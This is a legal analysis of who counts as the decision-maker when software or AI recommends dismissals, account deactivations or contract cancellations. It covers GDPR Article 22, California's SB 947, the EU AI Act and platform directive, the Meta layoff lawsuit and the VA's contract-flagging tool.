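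The employees gained less from winning this argument than the grant-holders did. In March 2025 Alsup ordered six departments to reinstate about 16,000 people, but the Supreme Court suspended the order in April because the non-profit groups whose claims it rested on had not adequately shown a right to sue. In September he ruled that OPM's directive was unlawful but did not order reinstatement, because many of the employees had found other work and he thought the Supreme Court would overturn such an order. He required the agencies to tell the employees in writing that their performance was not the reason they lost their jobs.

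### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22(1) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects, as a dismissal does. There are exceptions, such as when a national law authorises the decision. Employers can also try to avoid the restriction in the way Green described, by having a person approve the software's recommendations.

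The Court of Justice of the European Union made that harder in its *SCHUFA* judgment of 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it unfavourable information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

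The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if another party "draws strongly" on it when establishing, carrying out or ending a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a lender almost always refuses a consumer loan when the score is too low. The Court of Justice was concerned that if only the lender made a decision, there would be a gap in protection, because SCHUFA could refuse to explain its score and the lender usually did not know the method. Judge Lin had a similar concern in *Mobley v. Workday* about bias that employers could not see in a vendor's software.

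Because the judgment covers ending a contract as well as making one, it could apply to a vendor whose score leads an employer to dismiss someone. But the court did not specify how much reliance on a score is enough, so a score that settles 60% of cases might or might not qualify. Its reasoning also fits an outside vendor better than an employer that runs its own system. Such an employer both produces the score and acts on it, so it cannot pass the duty to explain to anyone else.

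A ruling of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal on 4 April 2023 is more useful for in-house systems. Uber had closed the accounts of drivers in Britain and Portugal for alleged fraud. The company said that software only flagged suspicious activity, and that a specialist team investigated before anyone lost an account. A lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court did not, because Uber had not shown that the team's involvement was much more than purely symbolic, or explained the reviewers' qualifications and knowledge. It therefore treated the closures as solely automated decisions. In a related ruling the same day, the court held that Uber also had to explain other automated decisions, including how it assigned rides to drivers.

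The two Dutch courts differed mainly over how much proof Uber had to provide. The lower court accepted Uber's description of its procedure, but the appeal court wanted evidence of what the reviewers contributed. The appeal court's approach is fairer to the drivers, who could not observe the review. Uber could have produced case notes, or examples of flagged drivers whose accounts its staff had left open.

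### The tests on one set of facts

Suppose a city's law allows only the parks director to dismiss parks staff. The budget office, which has no authority over them, runs software that scores all 300 employees. The office sends the director the names of the 30 lowest scorers and recommends dismissing them. She reads their files and asks to keep two people. The office agrees to keep one but insists on dismissing the other, and tells her that the rest of the list is final. She signs 29 dismissal letters.

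| Test | What a court looks for | Legal examples | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | The person whom the law empowers to decide | NEH's chair and Council | The director, who had the power and signed |
| Actual control | Whose choice prevails in a disagreement | The NEH grants, *AFGE v. OPM* | The budget office |
| Degree of reliance | How strongly the outcome depends on automated processing | *SCHUFA*, the Uber ruling | Probably the software's score, if EU law applies |

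A court that considered only legal authority would uphold all 29 dismissals, as long as they broke no other law. It would also have approved the NEH letters, because McDonald's name was on them. A removal needs legal authority to be valid, but that authority is poor evidence of who made the decision.

Judged by actual control, the budget office clearly made the decision to dismiss the employee whom the director tried to keep, because it stopped her from using her power to spare that person. The other 28 dismissals are harder to attribute, because she read those employees' files and may have agreed that they should go. But once the office told her that the list was final, her agreement made no difference. McMahon treated all the NEH terminations as DOGE's decisions, even though McDonald had objected to only some of them. If the budget office had accepted both of the director's objections and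 invited more, she would have been the decision-maker for all 28 dismissals that followed.

The reliance test is less certain on these facts. Of the 30 people the software placed at the bottom, 29 lost their jobs, which resembles the lenders' treatment of low scores in *SCHUFA*. However, the director read every file, which is more than Uber proved about its reviewers, and one person kept their job as a result. The city could therefore argue that the decisions were not solely automated. A strong answer is that she had no power over the rest of the list, since a review that cannot change the result is symbolic however careful it is. The 29 out of 30 figure is weaker evidence, as any agreement rate is.

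The case is harder if the director uses the software herself and there is no budget office to overrule her. If she approves all 30 names without reading the files, she still has both legal authority and control, and an American court would probably find that she made the decision. The actual control test works well against a person like Fox, who insists on a result, but a manager can reject software's recommendation unless somebody has designed the process to prevent it. The reliance test is more useful here because it covers a manager who could have disagreed but never seriously considered it.

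The tests also lead to different remedies, so a court need not choose one for every purpose. If the wrong person controlled a public employee's dismissal, a court may declare it invalid. If a score counts as the decision under the GDPR, the employer or vendor must justify the automation and provide the protections the law requires. Actual control is the better test of whether a removal is valid, because relying heavily on a good adviser is often sensible and sometimes legally required. Reliance is the better test of who must explain a score, because the organisation that calculated it usually knows most about it.

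### Records that would show who decided

The most useful evidence is usually a disagreement between the recommender and the official. In the parks example, an email refusing the director's request would be more useful than any number of signed letters. McDonald's email of 1 April was just as useful, because he wrote it before anyone had sued and he had a reason to describe himself as the decision-maker. A court also needs the reply, or evidence of what happened next, since an official may object and then be persuaded.

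If the two sides never disagreed, the evidence has to show whether the official could have refused. That evidence might include the instructions that came with the list, any target for the number of dismissals, and how managers who departed from earlier lists were treated. Dated versions of the list would show who added or removed each name. The approval software may also record whether managers could reject a name and whether they opened the files. The sending account and the document's history would show who wrote and sent the letters. If a language model produced the reasons, the prompts and its original answers would show how much a human changed.

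The humanities case shows how much the answer can depend on obtaining such records. In July 2025, before the grant-holders had received internal documents, McMahon thought they had not shown that their *ultra vires* claim was likely to succeed. The government's official record contained 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT or explained how the grants were chosen. She ordered the government to produce more, and it handed over about 3,700 but withheld 96 as privileged. She then ordered it to release those too, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. After reviewing the emails, spreadsheets and testimony, she reached the opposite conclusion about DOGE's authority.

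Some records no longer existed. McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh had used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, McDonald testified that he had set his messages to disappear after "a matter of days". McMahon criticised the officials for failing to preserve records but refused to penalise the government. The grant-holders had already proved their case from other documents, and they had not shown that anyone deleted messages to keep evidence out of the lawsuit. A dismissed employee whose manager discussed the list only on such an app might have no other documents.

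## What human review and what right to contest the law requires of employers

The humanities grant-holders learned who had decided because a judge ordered the government to hand over its emails. Most dismissed workers never get such a court order, so they depend on what legislation requires employers to check, record and disclose. Some rules apply only when no person took a meaningful part in the decision, so an employer can avoid them by adding a competent reviewer. Others still apply when a person made the decision but relied heavily on software. These include California's SB 947, the most detailed American law on AI and dismissal.

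### SB 947: reliance and corroboration

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, also called the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the full text. The law covers any *automated decision system*, which is software that uses AI, statistics or data analysis to produce a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, that assists or replaces human judgment. The definition excludes calculators and databases, but National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* says attendance analytics and customer ratings could qualify. Public and private employers of every size must comply, as CDF Labor Law (2026), a law firm that represents employers, noted before the signing.

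An employer may not rely "solely" on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it "primarily relies" on the output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. The reviewer may use the data behind the output or other relevant evidence, such as managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer finds it "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading", the employer may not use it for the decision. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and reports chronic absenteeism. If the reviewer finds from the personnel file that the employee was on protected leave, the reviewer has to reject the report.

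This allows even a junior reviewer to stop the employer from using the output by finding it misleading, and no executive can lawfully overrule that finding. But the law does not require the reviewer to understand the system, have enough time, or be independent of the manager who wants the dismissal. It also lets the reviewer check the output against the same data that produced it, which would not reveal a mistake in the data. In June, the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026) analysed a version that would have required an independent investigation. A reviewer asked to *corroborate* a conclusion may look mainly for evidence that supports it.

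The law does not define "primarily relies", which has at least two plausible readings. Suppose software flags 20 of a company's 500 employees, and a manager reads all 20 files and dismisses 12 people. If the phrase means the evidence that weighed most with the manager, the company relied primarily on the files. If it means that these people would have kept their jobs without the software, the company relied primarily on the flags, because nobody opened the other 480 files. The second reading protects workers better, but it fits the word "primarily" less well, since a minor factor can also change the outcome. According to the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026), an earlier draft from March required review whenever an employer used an output to assist a decision. That wording avoided the ambiguity because it would have covered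 almost every use.

### Notice, data and enforcement

An employer that relied primarily on a system must give the employee a separate written notice, in plain language, when it announces the decision. In the notice, the employer must disclose that it relied primarily on the system, confirm that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, name a human contact, and state that it may not retaliate. The employee can then ask for "a meaningful, objective description" of their own data that the system used. The law does not require the employer to explain how the system weighed the data, hear the employee before deciding, or reconsider the decision afterwards.

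Only public officials can clearly enforce these duties. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), which shows the changes between drafts, records that legislators removed a worker's right to sue for damages and made enforcement by the Labor Commissioner optional. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, but the law does not specify how to count violations. A company that dismissed 1,000 people without corroboration or notice would owe $1 million if each omission counted separately. Officials who sue can also seek injunctions and punitive damages. California's Private Attorneys General Act lets employees sue on the state's behalf for some Labor Code penalties, and SB 947 does not exclude it, so workers' lawyers will probably try to use it.

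One provision shifts the burden of proof to the employer once the enforcing official shows that it used a system to make a decision. The employer must then prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules on review and notice. The provision is carelessly drafted, however. It covers the use of a system for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", and *deactivation* means closing a gig worker's account. Legislators removed that word from the main duties but left it here, where they should probably have replaced it with "termination". An employer could argue that the burden never shifts in a dismissal case. A court should reject that argument, because the same sentence goes on to require proof about a "disciplinary or termination decision".

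Some employees get no protection from the law. A union can waive it in a collective agreement if the waiver is explicit and the agreement itself protects members from algorithmic management. The law also exempts systems that employers need to comply with certain federal aviation, space and defence requirements.

### The vetoed bill and the employers' objections

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, in October 2025. It too banned sole reliance on software for discipline and dismissal, and it required human review of decisions that software primarily made. According to Mintz's *California Passes "No Robo Bosses" Act* (2025), SB 7's definition of an employment-related decision also included pay, schedules, hiring, promotion, training and the assignment of work. Employers would have had to tell workers about a system at least 30 days before using it, according to Law360's *Calif. Legislators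 OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI*, and workers could have requested a copy of their data from the last 12 months. SB 7 also covered independent contractors. SB 947 dropped the advance notice, the contractors and most decisions other than discipline and dismissal, and it replaced the copy of the data with a description.

The coalition against SB 7, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that treating contractors like employees would add "unnecessary burdens and expenses", particularly for small businesses. State senator Steven Choi, in a *Veto Request* (2025), complained that the bill regulated low-risk tools and decisions in which humans already took part, while letting unions bargain the rules away. Newsom accepted much of this. He wrote that SB 7 imposed "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools", and he thought its restrictions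 could take away a useful way to reward good employees, as HR Dive reported. When the legislature passed SB 7 that September, Jerry McNerney, the senator who wrote both bills, had said that it banned no system and set only "commonsense guardrails".

The narrower law answers most of the objection that regulation would be too broad. A shop that uses software to plan shifts owes its staff nothing under SB 947 until it uses the output to punish or dismiss someone. California Farm Bureau's *Automated Decision-Making System, Tech Displacement Notification Bills Clear Senate* (2026) still opposed SB 947 for its compliance costs and legal risks. The compliance costs should be modest for a single dismissal, because a careful manager would read the file anyway. They could be considerable in a layoff of thousands, where employers use software to avoid reading every file. But a data error can also harm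 the most people in a large layoff, so cost is a poor reason to exempt large layoffs.

The hiring experiments weaken Choi's point about decisions that already involve humans, because people often passed on a system's bias even though they were free to reject its advice. McNerney and the unions argued for the final law more simply, by pointing to the systems' mistakes. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* quotes McNerney's warning that AI systems are "prone to errors, bias, and misjudgments", and his office said that workplace monitoring software had already led to mistaken dismissals. Such errors are a reason to check the output, but they don't show that a check as loosely defined as California's will catch them.

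### The Andon Market dismissal under the new law

If SB 947 had been in force when Andon Labs dismissed the shop worker on Luna's recommendation, it would have applied to the company despite its size. Luna would probably have counted as an automated decision system, because the definition explicitly includes recommendations. Human staff reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal, so the company did not rely solely on Luna.

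Whether Andon Labs *primarily* relied on Luna is much harder to decide. Luna kept the attendance log, reviewed the worker's record and set out the case for dismissal. But staff already knew about earlier conversations with the worker, and one of them had asked whether the worker was "the right fit" before Luna proposed anything worse than a warning. Andon Labs could say that it had reached its own view and that Luna's output matched it. The law is awkward here because the more an employer steers a system towards the answer it wants, the more easily it can deny relying on the system. An employer that did not primarily rely on the system owes the worker no corroboration and no notice.

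If the company did primarily rely on Luna, a reviewer could have done the corroboration in an hour by checking the time clock, the card receipts and the earlier warnings. The reviewer might also have found the recommendation misleading if it cited all 17 late arrivals, since Luna had excused eleven of them. In that case the company could not have used the recommendation, but it could still have dismissed the worker based on the clock records and its own warnings, because SB 947 restricts the use of the output and not the dismissal itself.

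The company would have had to give the news in person and provide a written notice naming a human contact. On request, it would also have had to describe the worker's data, such as clock-in times and purchases. The worker might have learned something about the staff's messages to Luna, because the law defines employee data as any information that "relates to, or describes" an employee, however the employer obtained it. But a description need not quote the messages, and a critic of the dismissal would most want to see exactly how the question about fit was worded.

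### Other tests of human involvement

When Newsom vetoed SB 7, he pointed to rules that the California Privacy Protection Agency was about to adopt. These took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using automated decision technology for important decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They apply to companies that the state's consumer privacy act covers, which are mainly larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data. The rules regulate technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, and they treat a decision as having human involvement only if the reviewer does three things:

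- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- reviews and analyses the output together with any other relevant information;
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

This test defines review better than SB 947 does. Michael McDonald would have failed it over the humanities grants, because DOGE did not let him change the outcome. A manager who approves 200 dismissals without reading them would also fail, because the manager has not analysed anything. But if a reviewer passes the test, the rules no longer apply to the decision, and the worker loses the notice before use, the right to opt out and the right to an explanation. An employer that fails the test can avoid the opt-out by offering an appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision. SB 947 leaves these rules in place, so a worker whose manager did review a heavily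 weighted score would still get SB 947's notice.

Most of the special protections in the European Union's GDPR also apply only when no human makes the decision. Article 22(1) restricts solely automated decisions, and the *SCHUFA* judgment extended it to some scores that others rely on. An employer may still automate a decision if a contract requires it or the employee explicitly agrees, but Article 22(3) then gives the employee the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the result. Those exceptions rarely fit a dismissal, because an employer can hardly show that it needed to dismiss someone without human judgment, and an employee who fears losing their job cannot freely refuse consent.

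Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the assessor had actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

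That suggestion is very useful for dismissals. A worker scored at 82 for risk of misconduct could learn that the score would have been 40 without three absences, and could then show that two of them were medical leave. The court also ruled that an assessor claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests, and that national law may not automatically exclude access. In Houston, by contrast, the teachers could stop their employer from using a secret score but had no right to see how SAS produced it.

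The United Kingdom relaxed its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions have applied since February 2026. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing that involvement must consider how far profiling produced the decision. British employers may now automate significant decisions more freely if they give the person information about the decision, let them make representations, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Tighter limits remain where the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. An employer that lets software dismiss people for sickness absence would usually fall under those limits, and would still have to defend the dismissal as fair before an employment tribunal.

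The EU's AI Act applies even when a human makes the final decision. It classes systems meant for decisions about ending employment as high-risk. Employers must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, tell workers before using a system on them, and keep its logs for at least six months if they control them. The system's designers must enable overseers to understand its limits, override it and remain aware of automation bias. People seriously affected by a decision can ask for its main elements and the part the system played in it. A July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027.

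Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, governs US federal agencies' own use of AI. It classes AI as *high-impact* when the output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects matters such as someone's rights or employment. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its effects, train its operators and provide human oversight. They must also give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, and employees generally cannot sue to enforce such a memorandum. A federal employee with a property interest in the job is better off relying on *Stone* and *Ward*.

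| Rule | Trigger | Review required | Notice | Appeal | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 947 (from July 2027) | Employer primarily relies on an output to discipline or dismiss | Human corroboration | Written, with the decision | None | $500 per violation; state lawsuits |
| California privacy rules | Technology decides without qualifying human involvement | None if the worker can opt out | Before use | Opt-out or human appeal | State fines and orders |
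| GDPR | Solely automated decision with significant effects | Human intervention on request | When collecting data; explanation on request | Right to contest | Compensation; fines |
| UK 2025 Act | No meaningful human involvement in a significant decision | Human intervention on request | Information about the decision | Right to contest | Compensation; fines |
| EU AI Act (from December 2027) | High-risk system used in employment | Trained overseer with authority | Before use; explanation on request | None of its own | Fines; complaint to a regulator |
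| M-25-21 | Output is a principal basis for a federal decision | Human oversight | No individual notice specified | Human review where appropriate | Agency must stop non-compliant use |

None of these rules clearly guarantees a chance to answer the case before losing the job, which *Loudermill* requires for protected public employees. The European rights to contest a decision come closest, but an employer can satisfy them after the dismissal, when a manager may be reluctant to admit a mistake. California comes closest to requiring a check before dismissal, but the worker takes no part in it.

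### *Does 1–26 v. Meta* and the problem of proof

All these duties depend on someone establishing what the software did. The lawsuit that 26 employees filed anonymously in July 2026 over the Meta layoffs shows how difficult that is for workers who have seen none of the internal records. NDTV's *Meta Lawsuit Shows That If AI Fires You*, a Reuters analysis, lists the tools they say penalised people on medical or family leave: an assistant called Metamate, a "second brain" that tracked workers' messages and documents, and a productivity score based on keystrokes, screen content, emails and browsing. Meta replied that humans made all the decisions, and denied choosing whom to dismiss based on employees' use of AI.

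The employees had agreed to resolve disputes through *arbitration*, in which a paid private arbitrator decides the case instead of a court. Their agreements still let them ask a court for temporary orders, so they asked Judge William Orrick to stop the layoffs until the arbitrators had ruled. He refused an emergency order on 17 July. He thought they had raised "serious questions" about the merits, according to Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*. But they also had to show that they would suffer harm that no later award could repair, and he thought money could make up for lost pay, shares and health insurance.

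Orrick was more concerned about four employees whose visas depended on Meta and who might have to leave the country within 60 days. He ordered the company to explain in a declaration how and why it had selected those four. The other 22 got no such explanation, so in practice immigration status determined who could learn anything about the selection.

On the evidence about AI, Orrick observed that the employees "were not in the rooms where it happened". They could not rebut Meta's account, and he said he had to take the company at its word, but he did not find that Meta had told the truth. He was ruling within days of the complaint, before the employees had obtained internal documents, and said he might change his mind if they found evidence that Meta had used AI improperly. The employees' lawyers publicly asked current and former staff to come forward, because "Meta holds virtually all the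 relevant information".

The employees had not filled the gap by August. Meta argued that an injunction would set "a dangerous and unworkable precedent" and that arbitrators could grant everything the employees wanted (MLex, *Meta opposes injunction for laid-off employees*, 2026). The employees replied that Meta could not categorically deny using AI in its decisions (MLex, *Laid-off Meta employees file reply backing injunction in US case*, 2026). At the hearing on 24 August, Orrick said they were unlikely to get the injunction. The record had not persuaded him that they would probably win (Miller, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*, 2026). He thought arbitration was a better place for the claims and said the employees could ask for an independent audit of the layoffs there.

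An audit could settle much of the dispute by comparing how often Meta selected people who had taken leave with how often it selected similar people who had not. But each employee must arbitrate alone and in confidence. If an arbitrator ordered an audit that revealed a disparity, thousands of other dismissed workers might never hear of it. Christine Webber, a lawyer for employees who is not involved in the case, told Reuters that even someone who proved a system discriminatory would have "no way of sharing that information with other employees". Claims about a scoring system also need statistics on many people, and gathering them 26 times is wasteful. Companies say that arbitration is faster and cheaper than a trial, which may be true when the dispute is about one person's conduct.

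Arbitration agreements do not bind the state, however. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court let the federal discrimination agency seek damages for an employee who had agreed to arbitrate, because the agency itself had not signed the agreement. A California appeals court applied the same principle to the Labor Commissioner in a 2023 case about Uber and Lyft drivers. Many employers could have forced workers' suits into arbitration anyway, so workers like Meta's lost less than it first appears when legislators removed the right to sue from SB 947. The Commissioner can bring the evidence into open court, if the office has the staff and the will to pursue it.

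SB 947 would also have changed the argument about who decided. Meta could answer a charge of *sole* reliance by saying that humans made the decisions, but not a charge of primary reliance, because a human can decide mainly on the basis of a score. If the Labor Commissioner proved that Meta had used a system to make the selections, Meta would have to produce evidence of what its managers relied on. Meta might object that choosing people for a mass layoff is not a "termination decision", which the law does not define, but the ordinary meaning surely includes it. The requirement to produce evidence applies only to proceedings under SB 947, so it would not directly help the employees in their arbitrations.

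The official must still show that a system played a part. The law is circular here, because the worker learns of the system from a notice that an employer has to send only if it admits relying primarily on the system. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* describes a companion law, SB 951, which requires employers to disclose when automation has replaced the jobs in a mass layoff. It does not require them to disclose whether software chose who was laid off.

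Workers have a few ways to get evidence of how an automated system assessed them. California's discrimination regulations require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit Challenges Meta's Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions* cites the same regulations for their ban on systems with unequal effects. If the state's privacy act covers their employer, workers can also request the personal information the company holds about them, including inferences, without first proving that AI was used in the decision. Europeans can do the same under the general right of access in Article 15 of the GDPR, which covers scores even when a human made the final decision. Employers may resist by citing trade secrets, privilege or other people's privacy. But a productivity score that fell during medical leave, dated a week before the layoff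 list, would give a worker evidence to present to a judge or an arbitrator.

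## Contractors and platform workers

Many of the rules that let someone challenge a bad recommendation protect only employees. Suppose software puts two people who do the same work at the bottom of a list, and a manager in Britain ends both arrangements without reading either file. An employee with enough service can claim unfair dismissal, but a self-employed person usually has a claim only if the company broke the contract. In *Uber v Aslam* (2021), the UK Supreme Court held that Uber's drivers were "workers", a status between the two. Workers have a right to the minimum wage and paid holiday, but they cannot claim unfair dismissal. California's SB 947 does not cover contractors either.

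Some legal protections cover contractors as well as employees. The GDPR protects individuals in both groups, though not companies. The 1866 civil rights law at issue in *Smith v. Bray* forbids race discrimination in all contracts, so it protects independent contractors, whom Title VII does not cover. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected a rubbish haulier who said that a Kansas county had ended his contract because he criticised it. Contractors can therefore challenge a removal made for a forbidden reason, but they often cannot challenge one because it was careless.

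### Ending one government contract

Most US federal contracts let the government end them for its own convenience. The supplier then recovers its costs and a reasonable profit on the work it has done, but not the profit it expected from the rest. To win more, it usually has to prove bad faith or an abuse of discretion. A mistaken recommendation rarely taints such a termination in law, because the government does not need to show that the supplier did anything wrong. Proposed rules would also cut the time suppliers have to submit a settlement claim from one year to 90 days, according to the law firm Schwabe.

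When the government terminates a contract for default, it accuses the supplier of failing to perform and can make it pay the extra cost of a replacement. Courts look more closely at who made that decision. In *Schlesinger v. United States* (1968), the Navy had ended a cap maker's contract after pressure from a Senate committee. The company was technically in default, but the Court of Claims held the termination improper because the Navy had used the default as a pretext and had not exercised its own judgment about it. A supplier could make the same argument if a contracting officer declared a default only because software recommended it.

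### Debarment from future contracts

*Debarment* excludes a firm or person from new contracts throughout the federal executive branch, generally for no more than three years. Current contracts may continue, although agencies normally cannot extend them or add work. *Subpart 9.4* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's purchasing rulebook, allows debarment for causes such as fraud or a serious breach of contract. Officials may use debarment only to protect the government, not as punishment.

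The process begins when agency staff investigate and refer the case to the *suspending and debarring official*, who decides it. An AI system could easily influence the investigation and referral, for example by flagging invoices that look false.

If the official proposes debarment, the contractor receives a notice that describes the conduct and the grounds. The contractor has 30 days to respond, but the proposal immediately blocks new contracts unless the agency head finds a compelling reason for an exception. The agency must also enter the contractor in a government-wide database within three working days. A contractor can therefore lose work before it has answered the accusation, whereas *Loudermill* requires that protected public employees have a chance to respond before they are dismissed.

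The contractor may respond in person, in writing or through a representative. It must identify specific facts that contradict the notice, since a general denial is not enough. This is difficult if the case rests on a risk score, because the regulation does not list the referral or its underlying data among the notice's required contents.

Fact-finding follows if the contractor's response raises a genuine dispute about important facts that no conviction or civil judgment has settled. The contractor may then bring a lawyer, call witnesses and "confront any person the agency presents". If the agency presented only a software report, the contractor might have nobody to question. The contractor would still have a good argument that the report did not show that the misconduct more likely than not took place, the standard known as a preponderance of the evidence.

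The debarring official then decides on the administrative record, normally within 45 days of its closing if the important facts are not in dispute. Another official may make findings on disputed facts, and the debarring official can reject them only if they are arbitrary and capricious or clearly erroneous. This gives the fact-finder far more power than someone who only makes a recommendation. Even if misconduct is proved, the debarring official should consider whether the firm has repaid the money, disciplined those responsible or improved its controls before deciding whether to debar it. The contractor must show that the government can now trust it.

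In urgent cases, the official may suspend a contractor first and hear its response afterwards. Suspension requires only "adequate evidence", but agencies should consider whether other evidence corroborates the important allegations. An unexplained fraud score with no supporting documents would be hard to defend under that test.

These rules are from the version of *Subpart 9.4* dated 13 March 2026, but the government is rewriting the whole FAR. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes proposals of 23 June to revise twenty parts and replace model text that the government issued in 2025 as a temporary departure from the published rules. The White House budget office, OMB (2026), plans two more packages for the remaining parts. A supplier facing debarment should therefore check which version its agency is using.

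### Why a secret finding of dishonesty is different

An agency could avoid all these steps by quietly deciding that a firm is dishonest and rejecting its bids. In *Old Dominion Dairy v. Secretary of Defense* (1980), a federal appeals court in Washington held that this violates due process. Old Dominion depended on contracts to supply American military bases overseas. After auditors questioned its billing, a contracting officer concluded that the company lacked integrity and denied it a contract. It lost a second contract because of the same finding. The company could not respond, because it learned of the accusation only after losing the work.

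Old Dominion had no property interest in contracts that it had not yet won. The court relied instead on the Constitution's protection of liberty, which applies when the government accuses someone of dishonesty and uses the accusation to shut them out of their line of work. The government had to tell the company about the charges as soon as possible and let it respond before acting on them. The court did not require a formal hearing, and the company gained no right to any particular contract.

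The ruling depends on both the accusation and the exclusion. If software rates a supplier as too expensive, the supplier may lose the contract without damage to its reputation for honesty. If software labels the supplier a fraud risk and several agencies reject it because of the label, the supplier has a much stronger case, even if every buyer acted honestly and nobody used the word "debarment". Unlike Vincent Staub, the supplier would not have to prove that anyone had a forbidden motive.

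### The AI tool for Veterans Affairs contracts

In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer working for DOGE, built an AI tool to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could cancel. He had no experience in government or health care, and he finished the first version on his second day. A presidential order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and the VA said it had 76,000. ProPublica obtained the code and the list of flagged contracts, and reported that June that the tool had labelled more than 2,000 of them "MUNCHABLE".

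The tool gave an OpenAI model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA was already paying for. The model first extracted details such as the contract's value, then classified the contract by whether it directly supported patient care. The instructions did not define many of the terms they used or explain which contracts federal law required.

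The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. It flagged internet service as too remote from patient care. It found none of the relevant details in a contract to maintain ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely, so it treated the contract as administrative support and flagged it. The model also flagged many audit and compliance contracts, including one for work it described as essential to accurate medical records and billing. ProPublica found that the only instructions added to correct past errors dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag, so they pushed it towards cancelling more.

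Lavingia said VA staff corrected the wrong values and that no contract ended "without human review". The VA said its contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. Employees said the process was so opaque that they could not see who made the final choice. Earlier that year, before Lavingia arrived, some had only a few hours to defend a contract, and one email limited the justification to 255 characters. If the VA kept that limit for the tool's list, it would have made the model hard to correct, because an employee would have had about two sentences to explain what the model had missed in the rest of the contract.

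ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research. This overlap is weak evidence that the tool caused the cancellations. The VA had cancelled nearly 600 contracts in all, so a random list of 2,000 contracts would include about 16 of them. But two dozen is a minimum, because the VA had not given Congress or the public a full list.

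ProPublica reported that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the VA's inspector general to investigate the cancellations and their effect on veterans. An audit would reveal more than most lawsuits could. Even if a supplier proved that the model had misread its contract, it would still have to overcome the government's broad right to end the contract for convenience. The strongest objections to the tool concern the VA's patients and budget, and these don't give a supplier grounds to sue.

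### The European right to a human decision

For couriers and drivers, the equivalent of dismissal is deactivation, which can block an account temporarily or permanently. The European Union's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831*) requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end an account, whether the worker is self-employed or an employee.

If an automated system made or supported the decision, the company must give the worker written reasons by the date the decision takes effect. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the directive therefore covers many cases in which a manager approved a recommendation. The worker can also speak to a trained contact person and ask for a review, and the company must reply in writing, with reasons, within two weeks.

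If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the company must correct it within two weeks of adopting it, or pay compensation if it cannot. This drafting is awkward because the deadline can pass before the company replies to a request for review. A courier who asks for a review ten days after a deactivation may not get the reply until day 24. National legislators could solve this by counting the two weeks from the end of the review.

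The directive does not define how much the human decision-maker must do, but it requires platforms to have enough competent staff with the authority to override automated decisions, and it protects those staff from dismissal for doing so. If staff only signed off on automated decisions, a court could still treat the decisions as automated, as the Amsterdam court did with Uber's deactivations. Independent contractors who count as "business users" under an earlier EU regulation (broadly, those who sell to consumers through a platform as a business) keep the right to a human decision but not the right to reasons and review.

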